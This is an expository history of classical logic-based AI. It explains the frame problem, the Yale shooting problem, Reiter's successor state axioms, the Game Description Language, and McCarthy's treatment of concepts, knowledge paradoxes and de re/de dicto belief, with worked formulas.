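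McCarthy and Hayes suggested some remedies without working them out. One came from programming languages, where assigning a new value to one variable leaves all the others unchanged. A description of an action could likewise name the fluents it changes, and the program could presume the rest stay as they are. Another remedy was to add an operator meaning "normally" to the logic, though they warned that this idea was very tentative and might prove useless. Researchers later tried both.

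### STRIPS

Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson, later Genesereth's co-author, took the programmers' way out in 1971. Their planning program STRIPS, built at SRI for a wheeled robot called Shakey, describes an action by its preconditions and two lists:

```
move x from z to y
    preconditions:   on(x,z), clear(x), clear(y)
    delete:          on(x,z), clear(y)
    add:             on(x,y), clear(z)
```

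To predict the result, the program removes the deletions from its list of current facts and adds the additions. When A moves from B to C, `on(A,C)` and `clear(B)` replace `on(A,B)` and `clear(C)`. The fact `clear(A)` stays on the list because nothing removed it, so B can go on top of A. A hundred actions need a hundred such descriptions and no frame axioms.

This is so convenient that planning programs still use descendants of the method. But Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Action and Change*, point out that basic STRIPS cannot express uncertain outcomes, lasting connections between fluents, actions that only provide information (such as taking a temperature), or simultaneous actions. Simultaneity matters, for example, when you lift a table with a glass of water on it, because lifting the left side and then the right has a different effect from lifting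 both together.

It also gives up some of what attracted McCarthy to logic. A formula of the situation calculus can relate many situations, past and future, while a STRIPS program has one list of facts about one state. An entry on a delete list is an instruction for updating the list of facts, so a program can't use it as a statement about the world, for example to work out what must have happened earlier.

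### The frame problem "substantially solved"

Circumscription is McCarthy's method of assuming that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow. It seemed to offer the convenience of STRIPS within logic, because a single rule could replace the thousands of frame axioms. The rule was that facts persist through an event unless something is abnormal.

In his talk in Los Angeles in August 1985, McCarthy showed slides with rules for this. A block keeps its location after an event unless something is abnormal, and the same goes for its color. Further rules describe when something might be abnormal, and the program assumes that there are no other abnormalities. McCarthy compared this to the minimum principles of physics. He conceded that the situation calculus, as researchers had so far studied it, suited only separate actions with definite effects and could not handle several actions at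 once. But he considered the frame problem "substantially solved", though he added that he wouldn't be surprised if it recurred.

It recurred in October. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, both at Yale University, circulated a technical report about a gun.

### The Yale shooting problem

McDermott had himself helped to invent one of the non-monotonic logics. In the short version of their report, Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, complained that logicians had mostly studied the technical properties of these systems, while the people who wrote about everyday reasoning used default rules by intuition and ignored the technicalities. Hardly anyone had checked whether the logics gave the intended answers. They did so with four axioms, given here in slightly different notation:

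```
1.  holds(alive, S0)
2.  ∀s         holds(loaded, result(load, s))
3.  ∀s         holds(loaded, s)  →  ab(alive, shoot, s)
                                     ∧ holds(dead, result(shoot, s))
4.  ∀f ∀e ∀s   holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, e, s)  →  holds(f, result(e, s))
```

Line 1 means that a certain person is alive at the start. Line 2 means that loading the gun always leaves it loaded. Line 3 means that anyone shot with a loaded gun is dead afterwards, and that the fact that they were alive is abnormal with respect to the shooting, so it need not persist. Line 4 is the general frame rule that any fact f persists through any event e unless f is abnormal with respect to e.

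Now somebody loads the gun, waits, and shoots, resulting in situations S1, S2 and S3 respectively. The axioms contain nothing about waiting, because nothing of interest is supposed to happen during it.

The natural way to reason is forward in time. Nothing suggests that loading a gun harms anyone, so we assume that nothing abnormal happens and the person is still alive in S1. The gun is loaded in S1 by line 2. Nothing suggests that waiting changes anything, so by line 4 the person is still alive and the gun still loaded in S2. By line 3 the person is dead in S3. We had to accept one abnormality, since the person did not stay alive when the gun was fired.

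But we can also start at the end by assuming that being alive is not abnormal with respect to the shot. Then the gun can't have been loaded in S2, because by line 3 a loaded gun would have made being alive abnormal. The gun was loaded in S1, so it must have become unloaded during the wait, which is an abnormality by line 4. The person is alive in S2 and, by our assumption, is still alive in S3. This story also contains one abnormality.

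| | After loading (S1) | After waiting (S2) | After shooting (S3) | What is abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Intended model** | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded | dead | being alive, during the shot |
| **Unintended model** | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun unloaded | alive | being loaded, during the wait |

Every model has at least one abnormality, because without an earlier one the gun would stay loaded until S2 and line 3 would then produce one. Circumscription discards a model only if another model has some but not all of its abnormalities, and no others. The two models here each have one abnormality, a different one in each, so both are minimal. The program accepts only what is true in all minimal models, so it concludes that the person is alive until the shot but can't conclude whether the person survives it.

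A STRIPS program does not make this mistake. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues observe that the STRIPS rule "if loaded, then not alive" is not an ordinary logical implication and cannot be reversed. If it could, shooting a living person might unload the gun. McCarthy wanted facts that a program could use in any direction, and here this let the program reason from the person's survival to an empty gun.

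Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in Reiter's default logic and in McDermott's logic. They suggested that people prefer the model in which abnormalities occur as late as possible, a preference the published formalisms couldn't express. Lifschitz already had a new form of circumscription that could, but this didn't satisfy them, because somebody would still have to work out the right preference for each kind of problem and then devise an axiom to match it. They argued that the preference would be the real theory and the circumscription axioms would be "hopefully harmless decorations". McDermott soon rejected the logical approach as a whole.

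McCarthy (1986) replied to Hanks and McDermott in January 1986, in *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"*. He told them that their report raised important problems for AI, but that he was surprised by "the generality of your pessimistic conclusions about logic" given how little evidence they had. He thought revised axioms might handle the problem, perhaps by treating causes as objects that a program can reason about. To show that logic couldn't handle it, they would have to find a general property of the reasoning that logical systems lack. Researchers had found such a property once before, when they discovered that they needed non-monotonic reasoning.

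### Baker and Ginsberg's reply

Many others replied. Baker and Ginsberg (1989) cited eight proposed solutions in *Temporal Projection and Explanation* and remarked that later analysis, "most of it over coffee tables", had found technical flaws in most of them.

One group of solutions was based on the suggestion to prefer late abnormalities. This gives the right answer for load, wait and shoot, but fails on a variant that Baker and Ginsberg called the murder mystery. Somebody fires the gun at Fred and then waits, and at the end Fred is dead. Anyone would say the gun was loaded, but a program that prefers late abnormalities concludes that Fred survived the shot and died during the wait. Preferring early abnormalities places his death at the right moment, but still doesn't imply that the gun was loaded.

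Another group of solutions listed causes explicitly, so that shooting causes Fred to stop being alive, and allowed no change without a cause. These solutions handled the murder mystery but had difficulty with indirect effects. If a program also has a fluent `dead`, defined as "not alive", it should infer that shooting causes death. But minimizing the number of causes also permits other theories, including one in which loading the gun kills Fred.

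Baker and Ginsberg traced the problem to what "situation" had come to mean. In the situation calculus as Brachman and Levesque present it, a situation is a history of actions. Picking up block 1 and then block 2 leads to a different situation from picking them up in the opposite order, even if everything ends up in the same place. An abnormality in the shooting example therefore belongs to a particular history, such as "shooting after loading and waiting", and the program can remove it by changing what it infers happened earlier in that history.

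They attached abnormality to *states* instead. In their example, a state consists only of whether Fred is alive and whether the gun is loaded, so there are four. They also added an axiom that every consistent state describes some situation, whether or not it comes up in the story. So there must be a situation in which Fred is alive and the gun is loaded, and shooting him there would kill him. Shooting is therefore abnormal in that state in every model. The unintended model, in which the gun unloads itself during the wait, adds a second abnormality to this unavoidable one. That model is no longer minimal, so Fred dies.

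The method gives the right answer to the murder mystery for the same reason. A death during the wait would be an extra abnormality, whereas a death from a loaded gun adds none to those already accepted. However, somebody has to specify which fluents make up a complete description of the state. This is easy with one man and one gun, but Baker and Ginsberg called the requirement a fairly restrictive condition.

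### Reiter's successor state axioms

Most later work on the situation calculus adopted the solution that Reiter (1991) presented in *The frame problem in the situation calculus* and described in the subtitle as "a simple solution (sometimes)". Reiter, who had introduced McCarthy's talk in Los Angeles, had invented default logic, but this solution uses ordinary monotonic logic with no defaults.

It begins with the effects of actions, grouped by fluent. Only two actions in the shooting story affect whether the gun is loaded, if we make the natural assumption that firing it empties it. (In Hanks and McDermott's version it stays loaded.) Reiter wrote `do(a,s)` for the situation that follows when action a is carried out in s:

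```
a = load   →  loaded(do(a,s))
a = shoot  →  ¬loaded(do(a,s))
```

The next step is to assume that this list is complete. If the gun was not loaded before an action and is loaded after it, the action was loading. If the gun was loaded before and is not loaded after, the action was shooting:

```
¬loaded(s) ∧ loaded(do(a,s))  →  a = load
loaded(s) ∧ ¬loaded(do(a,s))  →  a = shoot
```

The last line already rules out the gun that unloads itself while someone waits. All four lines combine into one, called a successor state axiom. Its general form for a fluent F is:

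```
F(do(a,s))  ↔  γ⁺(a,s) ∨ ( F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a,s) )
```

Here γ⁺ stands for the conditions under which action a makes F true, and γ⁻ for those under which it makes F false. F is true after an action exactly when the action made it true, or when it was true already and the action did not make it false. For the shooting story this gives:

```
loaded(do(a,s))  ↔  a = load ∨ ( loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ shoot )
alive(do(a,s))   ↔  alive(s) ∧ ¬( a = shoot ∧ loaded(s) )
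```

The axiom for `alive` has nothing in place of γ⁺ because no action in the story brings anyone to life. To find out whether the person survives, the program works backwards from S3, replacing each question about a situation with one about the situation before it:

```
alive(S3)   ↔  alive(S2) ∧ ¬loaded(S2)     the action was shoot
loaded(S2)  ↔  loaded(S1)                  the action was wait
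loaded(S1)  ↔  true                        the action was load
```

So the gun is loaded in S2 and the person isn't alive in S3, and there is no second model. This backward method is called regression.

With 100 actions and 100 fluents, the program needs 100 successor state axioms, one for each fluent, and 100 precondition axioms, one for each action. It also needs the assumption that different names stand for different actions. Writing this out for every pair would take 4,950 statements, but a program can treat it as a convention. The successor state axioms stay fairly short because each mentions only the few actions that affect its fluent. For example, Brachman and Levesque's axiom for being broken mentions dropping a fragile object, setting off a bomb next to an object, and repairing it. The program can therefore infer that talking on the phone breaks nothing, without a separate axiom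 for that.

### What the solution assumes

Brachman and Levesque spell out several conditions behind Reiter's "sometimes". The axioms must include every way in which a fluent can change. No action may make the same fluent both true and false. Every action must have a definite effect, which excludes tossing a coin, because the formula can't express an outcome of "heads or tails". The basic notation also allows only a single agent who performs one action at a time, with no durations, gradual processes such as a bath filling, or unobserved events. Extensions of the situation calculus relax many of these limits.

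Completeness is the hardest of these to satisfy outside textbook examples. Suppose we learn that a guard sometimes unloads the gun. Under circumscription, we could add a line about guards without changing anything else. Under Reiter's method, the new line contradicts the axiom for `loaded`, which allows only shooting to empty the gun, so we have to rewrite that axiom. Hanks and McDermott noted that if several years passed between the wait and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded, but under Reiter's axiom it stays loaded until someone fires it.

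The preconditions raise the same difficulty. In one of Brachman and Levesque's examples, a robot with glue can mend anything broken, and without glue it can mend nothing. The assumption that the robot needs glue is harmless, but the assumption that glue is enough leaves out dried-up glue, a missing piece and anything else that might go wrong. This is the qualification problem, which McCarthy had illustrated with a rowboat, and Reiter's solution leaves it unsolved.

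McCarthy was right that Hanks and McDermott had given up on logic too early, since revised axioms do give the correct answer, and in the oldest kind of logic. But people don't follow the principle "assume as little abnormality as possible", as Hanks and McDermott recognized. A list of causes excludes the self-unloading gun, and a person has to write that list. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues describe a similar shift across the field, from methods that minimize change to methods that rule out changes no action has caused.

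Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguished the representational frame problem, which is how to write down briefly what stays the same, from the inferential one, which is how to avoid working it out fact by fact. Successor state axioms solve only the representational problem. To work out the result of a 50-step plan, a program with 100 fluents has to apply an axiom for each fluent at each step, or 5,000 times, even if every step changes only one thing. Thielscher's fluent calculus has axioms that describe how an action turns one whole state into the next by removing some facts and adding others, much as STRIPS does, but in logic.

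### Indirect effects

If you flip a switch, the bulb comes on, the room is bright, and you can read there. Nobody describing what a switch does would mention reading, which follows from the general fact that people can read in a bright room. The ramification problem is how to derive an action's indirect effects without listing them all. J. J. Finger, a doctoral student of Genesereth's at Stanford, named it in his 1987 thesis.

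Working out what an action changes is harder than it looks, because general facts can be satisfied in more than one way. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues use an example of Lifschitz's in which two switches control one light. The light is on exactly when both switches are up or both are down. At the start, switch 1 is up, switch 2 is down and the light is off. When switch 1 is flipped, both switches are down and the light comes on. But a program that has only the general fact about the light, and tries to keep changes to a minimum, could equally conclude that the light stayed off and switch 2 moved up by itself. As with the self-unloading gun, minimizing change doesn't rule out the wrong answer, because one thing changes besides switch 1 in either case.

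The usual remedy is to divide the fluents into basic ones, which actions change directly, and derived ones. The switch positions are basic and the light is derived. The program first works out the new positions, leaving switch 2 as it was because nobody touched it, and then uses the general fact to work out whether the light is on. Somebody still has to decide which fluents are basic, but this is usually easy for a device that people designed.

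Successor state axioms can accommodate indirect effects if one writes them in by hand:

```
light(do(a,s))  ↔  ( a = flip1 ∨ a = flip2 ) ∧ ¬light(s)
                   ∨  a ≠ flip1 ∧ a ≠ flip2 ∧ light(s)
```

This axiom is correct, but it no longer contains the simple fact about the two switches that made it correct. If an electrician installs a third switch, somebody has to revise the axiom and the axioms for anything that depends on the light, such as whether one can read. Later researchers found ways to compute successor state axioms automatically from general facts, if those facts have a suitable form. Baker and Ginsberg's method handles some indirect effects without preparing such axioms first. Given that a block can be in only one place, their program works out that a block it has moved is no longer where it was.

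### General game playing

Completeness is easy to guarantee in a game, because people make up its rules. In 2005 Genesereth's group at Stanford started a competition in general game playing, held at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Entrants write their programs without knowing which games will be played. Shortly before a match, each program receives the rules of the game in logic, and then has to play without human help. McCarthy wanted something similar from the advice taker, which was meant to work out what to do from sentences describing a situation.

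The rules are in the Game Description Language, which belongs to the same family as answer set programs. The word `true` marks a fact about the current position, `does` marks a player's move, and `next` marks a fact about the position after it. In the notation used earlier for the dead bird, these are the rules for the squares in tic-tac-toe, where M and N are the row and column and b stands for blank:

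```
next(cell(M,N,x)) :- does(xplayer, mark(M,N)), true(cell(M,N,b)).
next(cell(M,N,o)) :- does(oplayer, mark(M,N)), true(cell(M,N,b)).

next(cell(M,N,V)) :- true(cell(M,N,V)), distinct(V,b).
next(cell(M,N,b)) :- does(P, mark(J,K)), true(cell(M,N,b)), distinct(M,J).
next(cell(M,N,b)) :- does(P, mark(J,K)), true(cell(M,N,b)), distinct(N,K).
```

The first two lines give the effects of a move. The other three are frame axioms. A marked square keeps its X or O, and a blank square stays blank if the player marks a square in a different row or column. The language has no built-in assumption that facts persist. Whatever the program can't derive with a `next` rule is false in the next position, so if the author of the game left out the third line, every X and O would vanish one move after a player wrote it.

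The Game Description Language therefore leaves the frame problem to whoever writes the rules, much as the situation calculus did in 1969. This is tolerable because the squares of a board are all alike. Tic-tac-toe has 27 possible facts about squares (each of the nine can hold an X, an O or nothing) and 18 possible actions that mark a square (nine for each player), which makes 486 fact-action pairs. Three rules with variables cover every case in which a true fact stays true, and false facts need no rules. Everyday facts are less uniform, so the color of a vase, the whereabouts of a dog and the name of the prime minister would each need their own rules.

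Early game-playing programs used the logic in different ways. Fluxplayer, from Thielscher's group in Dresden, won in 2006. It reasoned about the rules with the fluent calculus and judged how close a position was to winning. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won the next two competitions by simulating large numbers of partly random games and choosing the moves that tended to turn out well. It used the rules mainly to find which moves were legal and what position came next. The original language covers only games without chance in which every player knows the whole position. In 2010 Thielscher published an extension for dice and hidden cards. It adds a player that moves at random and a keyword, `sees`, that specifies what each of the other players learns.

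## How can a program tell apart two descriptions of the same thing?

The rules about blocks, guns and board squares hold however we describe those things. If block A is also Fleur's favorite block, then moving A moves Fleur's favorite block. But rules about what people know can depend on the description. McCarthy's *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions* (1979) gives the example of Pat, who knows Mike's telephone number. Mary has the same number, but it doesn't follow that Pat knows Mary's number, since he may not know that she and Mike share a telephone. If Pat dials Mike's number, however, he also dials Mary's.

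The obvious translation into first-order logic is:

```
telephone(mary) = telephone(mike)
dial(pat, telephone(mike))
know(pat, telephone(mike))
```

First-order logic includes the rule that if a = b, whatever is true of a is true of b:

```
a = b     φ(a)
--------------
     φ(b)
```

Here φ(a) is any sentence about a. The rule correctly yields `dial(pat, telephone(mary))` from the line about dialing, but it also yields `know(pat, telephone(mary))` from the line about knowing, which is wrong. Dropping the rule would block both conclusions, along with most other useful reasoning about things that have more than one name. The fault is in the third line. `telephone(mike)` stands for some digits, say 333-3333, so that line connects Pat with the digits but omits whose number he thinks they are.

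### Sense, reference and opaque contexts

Frege came to the distinction between sense and reference by thinking about equality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if a statement of equality were only about the thing named, "the morning star is the evening star" would be no more informative than "the morning star is the morning star". Frege concluded that the sense of an expression is what matters after words such as "George knows that". On this view, in "Pat dialed Mike's telephone number", the phrase "Mike's telephone number" stands for digits, while in "Pat knows Mike's telephone number" it stands for a concept of the number.

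Frege offered no formal system for reasoning about senses. The logician Alonzo Church proposed a complicated one in 1951, with concepts of things, concepts of those concepts, and so on without end. According to the Encyclopedia, Church listed some 53 axiom schemes in various combinations and examined none of the combinations in detail.

The philosopher W. V. Quine drew a more skeptical lesson. He called contexts such as "Pat knows that ..." referentially opaque, and doubted that "there is someone who ..." could stand outside such a context and refer to someone inside it. In one of his examples, Philip knows that Cicero denounced the Roman conspirator Catiline, but not that Tully did, although "Tully" is another name for Cicero. If there is someone whom Philip doesn't know to have denounced Catiline, it would have to be Tully, but Tully is Cicero, and Philip knows that Cicero denounced him.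 Quine thought it illegitimate to ask whether there is such a person. This is a problem for anyone building a program to deal with people, because the program would need to store facts of this sort, such as "there is someone whom Pat suspects."

### Concepts as objects

McCarthy kept first-order logic exactly as it was, including the substitution rule, and added Frege's senses to the list of things that exist. Names of things start with a small letter, and names of concepts with a capital. So `mike` is Mike himself and `Mike` is the concept of Mike. The function `telephone` takes a person to a number, while `Telephone` takes a concept of a person to a concept of that person's number. A further function, `denot`, takes a concept to the thing it is a concept of. McCarthy usually left out the parentheses after functions with one argument. He discussed dialing only in English, but its formula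 in his notation is clear enough:

```
1.  denot Mike = mike          denot Mary = mary
2.  ∀P   denot Telephone P = telephone denot P
3.  telephone mary = telephone mike
4.  dial(pat, telephone mike)
5.  know(pat, Telephone Mike)
```

Line 2 means that you find the number a concept such as "Mike's number" refers to by finding the person and then that person's number. Lines 4 and 5 capitalize `telephone` and `mike` differently because people dial numbers but know them through concepts.

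By line 3, we can replace `telephone mike` in line 4 with `telephone mary`, which gives the conclusion about dialing, `dial(pat, telephone mary)`.

For knowing, the most that we can prove is this:

```
denot Telephone Mary  =  telephone denot Mary     line 2
                      =  telephone mary           line 1
                      =  telephone mike           line 3
                      =  telephone denot Mike     line 1
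                      =  denot Telephone Mike     line 2
```

The two concepts refer to the same number, but changing `Telephone Mike` to `Telephone Mary` in line 5 would require the concepts themselves to be equal, and nothing implies that they are. A small model confirms this. Let the two concepts be the English phrases "Mike's number" and "Mary's number", let `denot` take both phrases to 333-3333, and let Pat know only the first. Then all five lines are true but `know(pat, Telephone Mary)` is false, so no valid proof can derive it from them.

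Pat would learn Mary's number if he found out that she shares Mike's. To express this, a program needs sentences about facts that people know, and some of these will be facts about other people's knowledge. The predicate `know` can't express that Joe knows something about what Pat knows, because `know(pat, Telephone Mike)` is simply true or false. If the object of Joe's knowledge were a truth value, then by substitution he would know either every truth or none. McCarthy therefore added a function `Know`, whose value is a proposition, and a predicate `true`, which asserts a proposition:

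```
true Know(Pat, Telephone Mike)  ↔  know(pat, Telephone Mike)
true Know(Joe, Know(Pat, Telephone Mike))
true K(Pat, Equal(Telephone Mary, Telephone Mike))
```

The second line means that Joe knows *whether* Pat knows Mike's number. In English, knowing a number means knowing what it is, but knowing a proposition means knowing that it is true. McCarthy saw "no reason to impose this infirmity on robots", so `Know` works the same way for both. He used `K` for knowing *that* a proposition is true, which he defined as the proposition being true and the person knowing whether it is. The third line therefore means that Pat knows that the two numbers are the same. With suitable axioms about how people reason, a program could then conclude that Pat knows Mary's number.

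Quine's question about Philip now splits into two. The first is whether there is a *concept* of someone who denounced Catiline such that Philip doesn't know that this someone did so. There is, namely the concept `Tully`. The second is whether there is a *person* who denounced Catiline without Philip knowing it. To answer that, the program needs a function from people to Philip's concepts of them. If the function maps Cicero to the concept `Cicero`, and nobody else denounced Catiline, the answer is no. McCarthy warned against a "silly map" that takes Cicero to the concept "whoever denounced Catiline", since Philip would then know the fact trivially.

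### What McCarthy left open

McCarthy translated English sentences into this notation and gave a few axioms for each, but never a full set. A revised version of the paper, McCarthy (2000), still includes his remark that he was "not yet ready" to present one. He also declined to commit himself on what a concept is, though he recognized that this might make some readers nervous.

That leaves open when two expressions stand for the same concept, for example whether "not not Q" is the same proposition as Q. If a program treats all logically equivalent propositions as one, then anybody who knows a simple truth of logic knows all the difficult ones. Also, once propositions can contain "all" and "some", no program can decide in every case whether two of them are equivalent. If the program instead keeps every differently built proposition separate, somebody has to write axioms to connect them. McCarthy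 expected that researchers would have to study both.

It is also unclear what counts as knowing a number. Pat may know that Mike's number is the one written on a card at home, but still be unable to dial it. McCarthy proposed that Pat knows a number if he knows that it equals some standard concept, such as the digits 333-3333. McCarthy admitted that it was not obvious what the standard concept would be for knowing a person.

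Someone at Xerox's Palo Alto research center (PARC) tried a more procedural answer within weeks of the paper's appearance as a Stanford memo. PARC's *Examples from McCarthy's unpublished paper on concepts* (1979) rewrites his examples in KRL, a language for representing knowledge. In this version, Pat knows Mike's number if a search of Pat's own model of the world would find it. According to a comment, what it takes to be convinced that one has the thing itself, and not just a description of it, depends on the domain and the purpose. This seems a better answer than a fixed list of standard concepts, because a passport officer and a party guest need very different information to count as knowing who somebody is.

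McCarthy also had trouble with the effects of actions. He could prove in about 15 steps that Joe would know Mike's number, given that Pat knows it and wants Joe to know it. He then tried a longer story, in which Joe wants the number and tells Pat so, and Pat tells him. This required several frame axioms, and he couldn't reuse the earlier result because it didn't include what stays the same when Pat tells Joe the number. He called the treatment "not very satisfactory". The revised version mentions other axioms he expected to need, for example that Pat will know the number after looking it up and will dial it when appropriate.

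### Beliefs as quoted sentences

Another approach is to put what Pat knows in quotation marks:

```
know(pat, "telephone(mike) = 333-3333")
```

Everything between the quotation marks is a string of characters. The strings `"telephone(mike)"` and `"telephone(mary)"` are different even if Mike and Mary have the same number, so the substitution rule doesn't apply inside the quotation. This seems natural for a computer, which already stores sentences as strings. But strings can be too specific, since `"A = B"` and `"B = A"` are different strings that few people would count as different beliefs.

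The serious difficulty is a paradox. The logician Richard Montague published it in this form in 1963, building on work that he and David Kaplan had published three years earlier. Suppose a program reasons about a single knower and accepts two principles. The first is that whatever the knower knows is true. The second is that the knower knows everything the program can prove. If the program can also reason about replacing parts of strings, it can construct a sentence D that is true exactly when the knower doesn't know D. The trick, which goes back to Kurt Gödel, is to fill the blank in a template with the template's own text. The program can then prove:

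```
1.  D ↔ ¬know("D")               how D was built
2.  know("D") → D                whatever is known is true
3.  know("D") → ¬know("D")       from 1 and 2
4.  ¬know("D")                   from 3
5.  D                            from 1 and 4
6.  know("D")                    the program has just proved D
```

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Montague didn't need all of the second principle. Roughly, it is enough that the knower knows basic logic, draws the obvious conclusions, and knows that whatever it knows is true.

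One might hope to escape by reasoning only about belief, since beliefs can be false. In 1980 the philosopher Richmond Thomason showed that this doesn't help much. Take an agent that believes the laws of logic and the basic facts about strings, and draws the conclusions that follow from its beliefs. Suppose that whenever it believes something, it also believes that it believes it, and that it trusts itself, in the sense of believing "if I believe this, it is so". D is now the sentence that is true exactly when the agent does *not* believe it. The agent comes to believe each of these:

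```
1.  D ↔ ¬believe("D")            how D was built
2.  believe("D") → D             it trusts itself
3.  ¬believe("D")                from 1 and 2
4.  D                            from 1 and 3
5.  believe("D")                 it believes D, and is aware of that
```

The agent's beliefs in lines 3 and 5 contradict each other, so it ends up believing everything. The program reasoning about the agent stays consistent but can no longer predict anything useful about what the agent believes.

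One repair borrows Alfred Tarski's treatment of truth and divides the language into levels. First-level "know" applies only to sentences that don't contain the word, second-level "know" can also apply to sentences that contain first-level "know", and so on, so D can't be written at any level. This makes ordinary remarks hard to express, because "Joe knows most of what Pat knows" doesn't belong to any particular level. In 1986, Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proposed keeping D in the language but applying the principles about knowledge only to sentences that have a counterpart in modal logic, where "Pat knows that" is an operator, like "not", rather than a predicate of strings. D has no such counterpart, and they proved that the restricted principles are consistent. Other researchers let sentences like D be neither true nor false.

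One can also use modal logic itself, usually defining knowledge in terms of possible worlds. Basic modal logic has no names for sentences, so it can't express D. For the same reason it can't express "Pat knows everything that Mike told him", which a program might well need.

Treating concepts as objects doesn't remove the danger. The paradox comes from combining self-reference with strong principles about knowledge, and quotation marks are only one way to get self-reference. McCarthy wrote that plausible axioms for his concepts might lead to the paradox, and guessed that restricting the axioms about knowledge of knowledge could avoid it. He expected the restrictions to be somewhat unintuitive, like those that keep paradoxes out of set theory. His notation already had a function for substituting one concept into another, which he thought was probably harmless "until we want to form concepts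 of the laws of reasoning". Gödel's trick depends on expressing substitution within the language, so one would expect the trouble to start at about that point.

It's debatable how much this matters for a program that plans telephone calls. The program would be unlikely to come across D by accident, but its builders couldn't rely on what it proved if they knew that it could, in principle, prove anything.

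### Networks of concepts

Many AI programs of the 1970s stored knowledge in semantic networks, diagrams in which labeled links connect nodes. William Woods, in *What's in a Link* (1975), complained that the builders of these networks had often not settled what the nodes and links meant. A network could record that John's height is six feet by linking John to that value. Recording that John is taller than Sue is harder if nobody has measured them. One solution is to create a node for each person's height, whatever it may be, and add a "greater than" link from John's to Sue's. Nodes like these stand for descriptions, and two of them may turn out to describe the same thing.

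In *Intensional concepts in propositional semantic networks*, Maida and Shapiro (1982) made every node intensional, with no nodes for extensions. Propositions are nodes too, so one proposition can be about another, as when Joe knows that Pat knows something. The network's information about a concept consists of everything connected to its node.

In a network of this kind, Mike's number and Mary's number have separate nodes, and a third node represents the proposition that they are the same. The fact that Pat knows Mike's number is attached only to the first node, so the network doesn't conclude that Pat knows Mary's. The conclusion about dialing takes more work than in McCarthy's logic, because somebody has to supply a rule that whoever dials a number under one description also dials it under any other. Other relations that don't involve knowledge or belief, such as calling, owning and lifting,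 need similar rules. First-order logic makes these substitutions automatically, which is why its users have to take special care over knowledge and belief instead.

Merging two nodes in such a network once they turn out to describe the same thing would bring the original mistake back, because a record that Pat knows Mike's number would become a record that he knows Mary's. Maida and Shapiro discussed merging and splitting nodes as a possible account of human memory. They pointed out that both their networks and the psychologists' are prone to confusions about knowing unless someone adds more structure or domain-specific inference rules.

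### De re and de dicto

Many sentences about knowledge and belief have two readings. A composite number is the product of two smaller ones, such as 9 = 3 × 3, and in 1979 astronomers counted nine planets. Did the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who died in 1630, know that the number of planets is composite? On the *de dicto* reading (Latin for "about what is said"), the question is whether he knew this under the description "the number of planets". On the *de re* reading ("about the thing"), it is whether he knew that a certain number, which happens to be the number of planets, is composite. McCarthy wrote them like this:

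```
de dicto    true Knew(Kepler, Composite Number Planets)
de re       true Knew(Kepler, Composite Concept1 denot Number Planets)
```

It helps to read the second line from the right. `Number Planets` is a concept, `denot` takes it to the number 9, and `Concept1` takes 9 to the standard concept of nine. The line therefore means that Kepler knew that nine is composite, which he certainly did. McCarthy counted the first line as false. (The example is slightly unlucky. Kepler believed that there were six planets, and six is composite too, so he would have agreed with the sentence for the wrong reason.)

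The same device handles a remark that philosophers attribute to Bertrand Russell, "I thought that your yacht was longer than it is." With `denot` and `Concept1`, the program takes the yacht's actual length, say 12 meters, and represents the speaker as having believed that the yacht was longer than 12 meters, not that it was longer than itself.

Numbers have standard concepts, but people usually don't. In another of Quine's examples, Ralph sees a man skulking about and concludes that he is a spy. He also sees a man on the beach who he is sure is no spy. Both men are Bernard J. Ortcutt. Does Ralph believe that Ortcutt is a spy? McCarthy gave Ralph two concepts:

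```
denot P1 = ortcutt       true Believe(Ralph, Isspy P1)
denot P2 = ortcutt       true Believe(Ralph, Not Isspy P2)
```

These lines are consistent. Together with facts about where Ralph formed each concept, they can be used to predict that he may report the man he saw skulking and chat happily with the man on the beach. McCarthy also defined a simpler predicate, `believespy(ralph, ortcutt)`, which relates the two men directly. One version requires Ralph to hold the belief under several concepts of Ortcutt, so in this case it would be false both that Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy and that he believes him not to be one. McCarthy thought the notation was a rather tenuous analysis of the English sentence but adequate for predicting what Ralph would do. He thought the simpler predicate was useful in simpler circumstances.

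In most circumstances, people know the things around them under the descriptions that matter, so a program that always kept every description apart would miss many obvious conclusions. In *Ambiguity Tolerance and Non-monotonic Reasoning*, McCarthy (1981) used the example of a law against attempting to bribe a public official, which is ambiguous in the same way as the law about assaulting federal officers. He wanted the program to keep handling ordinary bribes even after somebody had noticed the ambiguity. Such ambiguity is common in real law. A law review article called *De Re and De Dicto* begins with a dozen cases, some of them hypothetical, in which the two sides seem to be answering different questions.

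In his 1985 notes, *Easy unsolved problems of AI*, McCarthy stated his proposal in one line, "ceteris paribus de re = de dicto", in a list of things that one may normally assume. It means that the two readings coincide, other things being equal. McCarthy (1990), in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, explained that the program assumes by default that a reference holds in both senses, and doesn't need to know that there are two. If the assumption leads to an inconsistency, the program can discover the ambiguity and deal with it, usually by splitting one concept into two or more. McCarthy offered this as an answer to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had argued that computers couldn't tolerate ambiguity.

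He gave no formula. For knowledge, a natural one in the style of his rules about birds would be:

```
know(p, X) ∧ denot X = denot Y ∧ ¬ab(aspect1(p, X, Y))  →  know(p, Y)
```

The default is that a person who knows a thing under one description knows it under any other, unless something is abnormal. This is reasonable for bribery, since people who bribe an official mostly know that the person is an official, but it is a poor assumption about telephone numbers. If the program is given only that Mike and Mary have the same number and that Pat knows Mike's, it will conclude that Pat knows Mary's, and will withdraw this only if given information to the contrary. To use the default safely, the program needs some information about which facts the person is likely to have come across.

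Without the default, McCarthy's theory avoids the wrong conclusion about Pat, but the five lines about the telephone leave open whether he knows Mary's number. To predict that he will look her up in the phone book, a program has to conclude that he *doesn't* know it, and it can't prove this just by failing to prove that he does. McCarthy thought that researchers had neglected this kind of conclusion. He mentioned Christopher Goad's method of proving that someone doesn't know a sentence by showing that there is a possible world in which the sentence is false.

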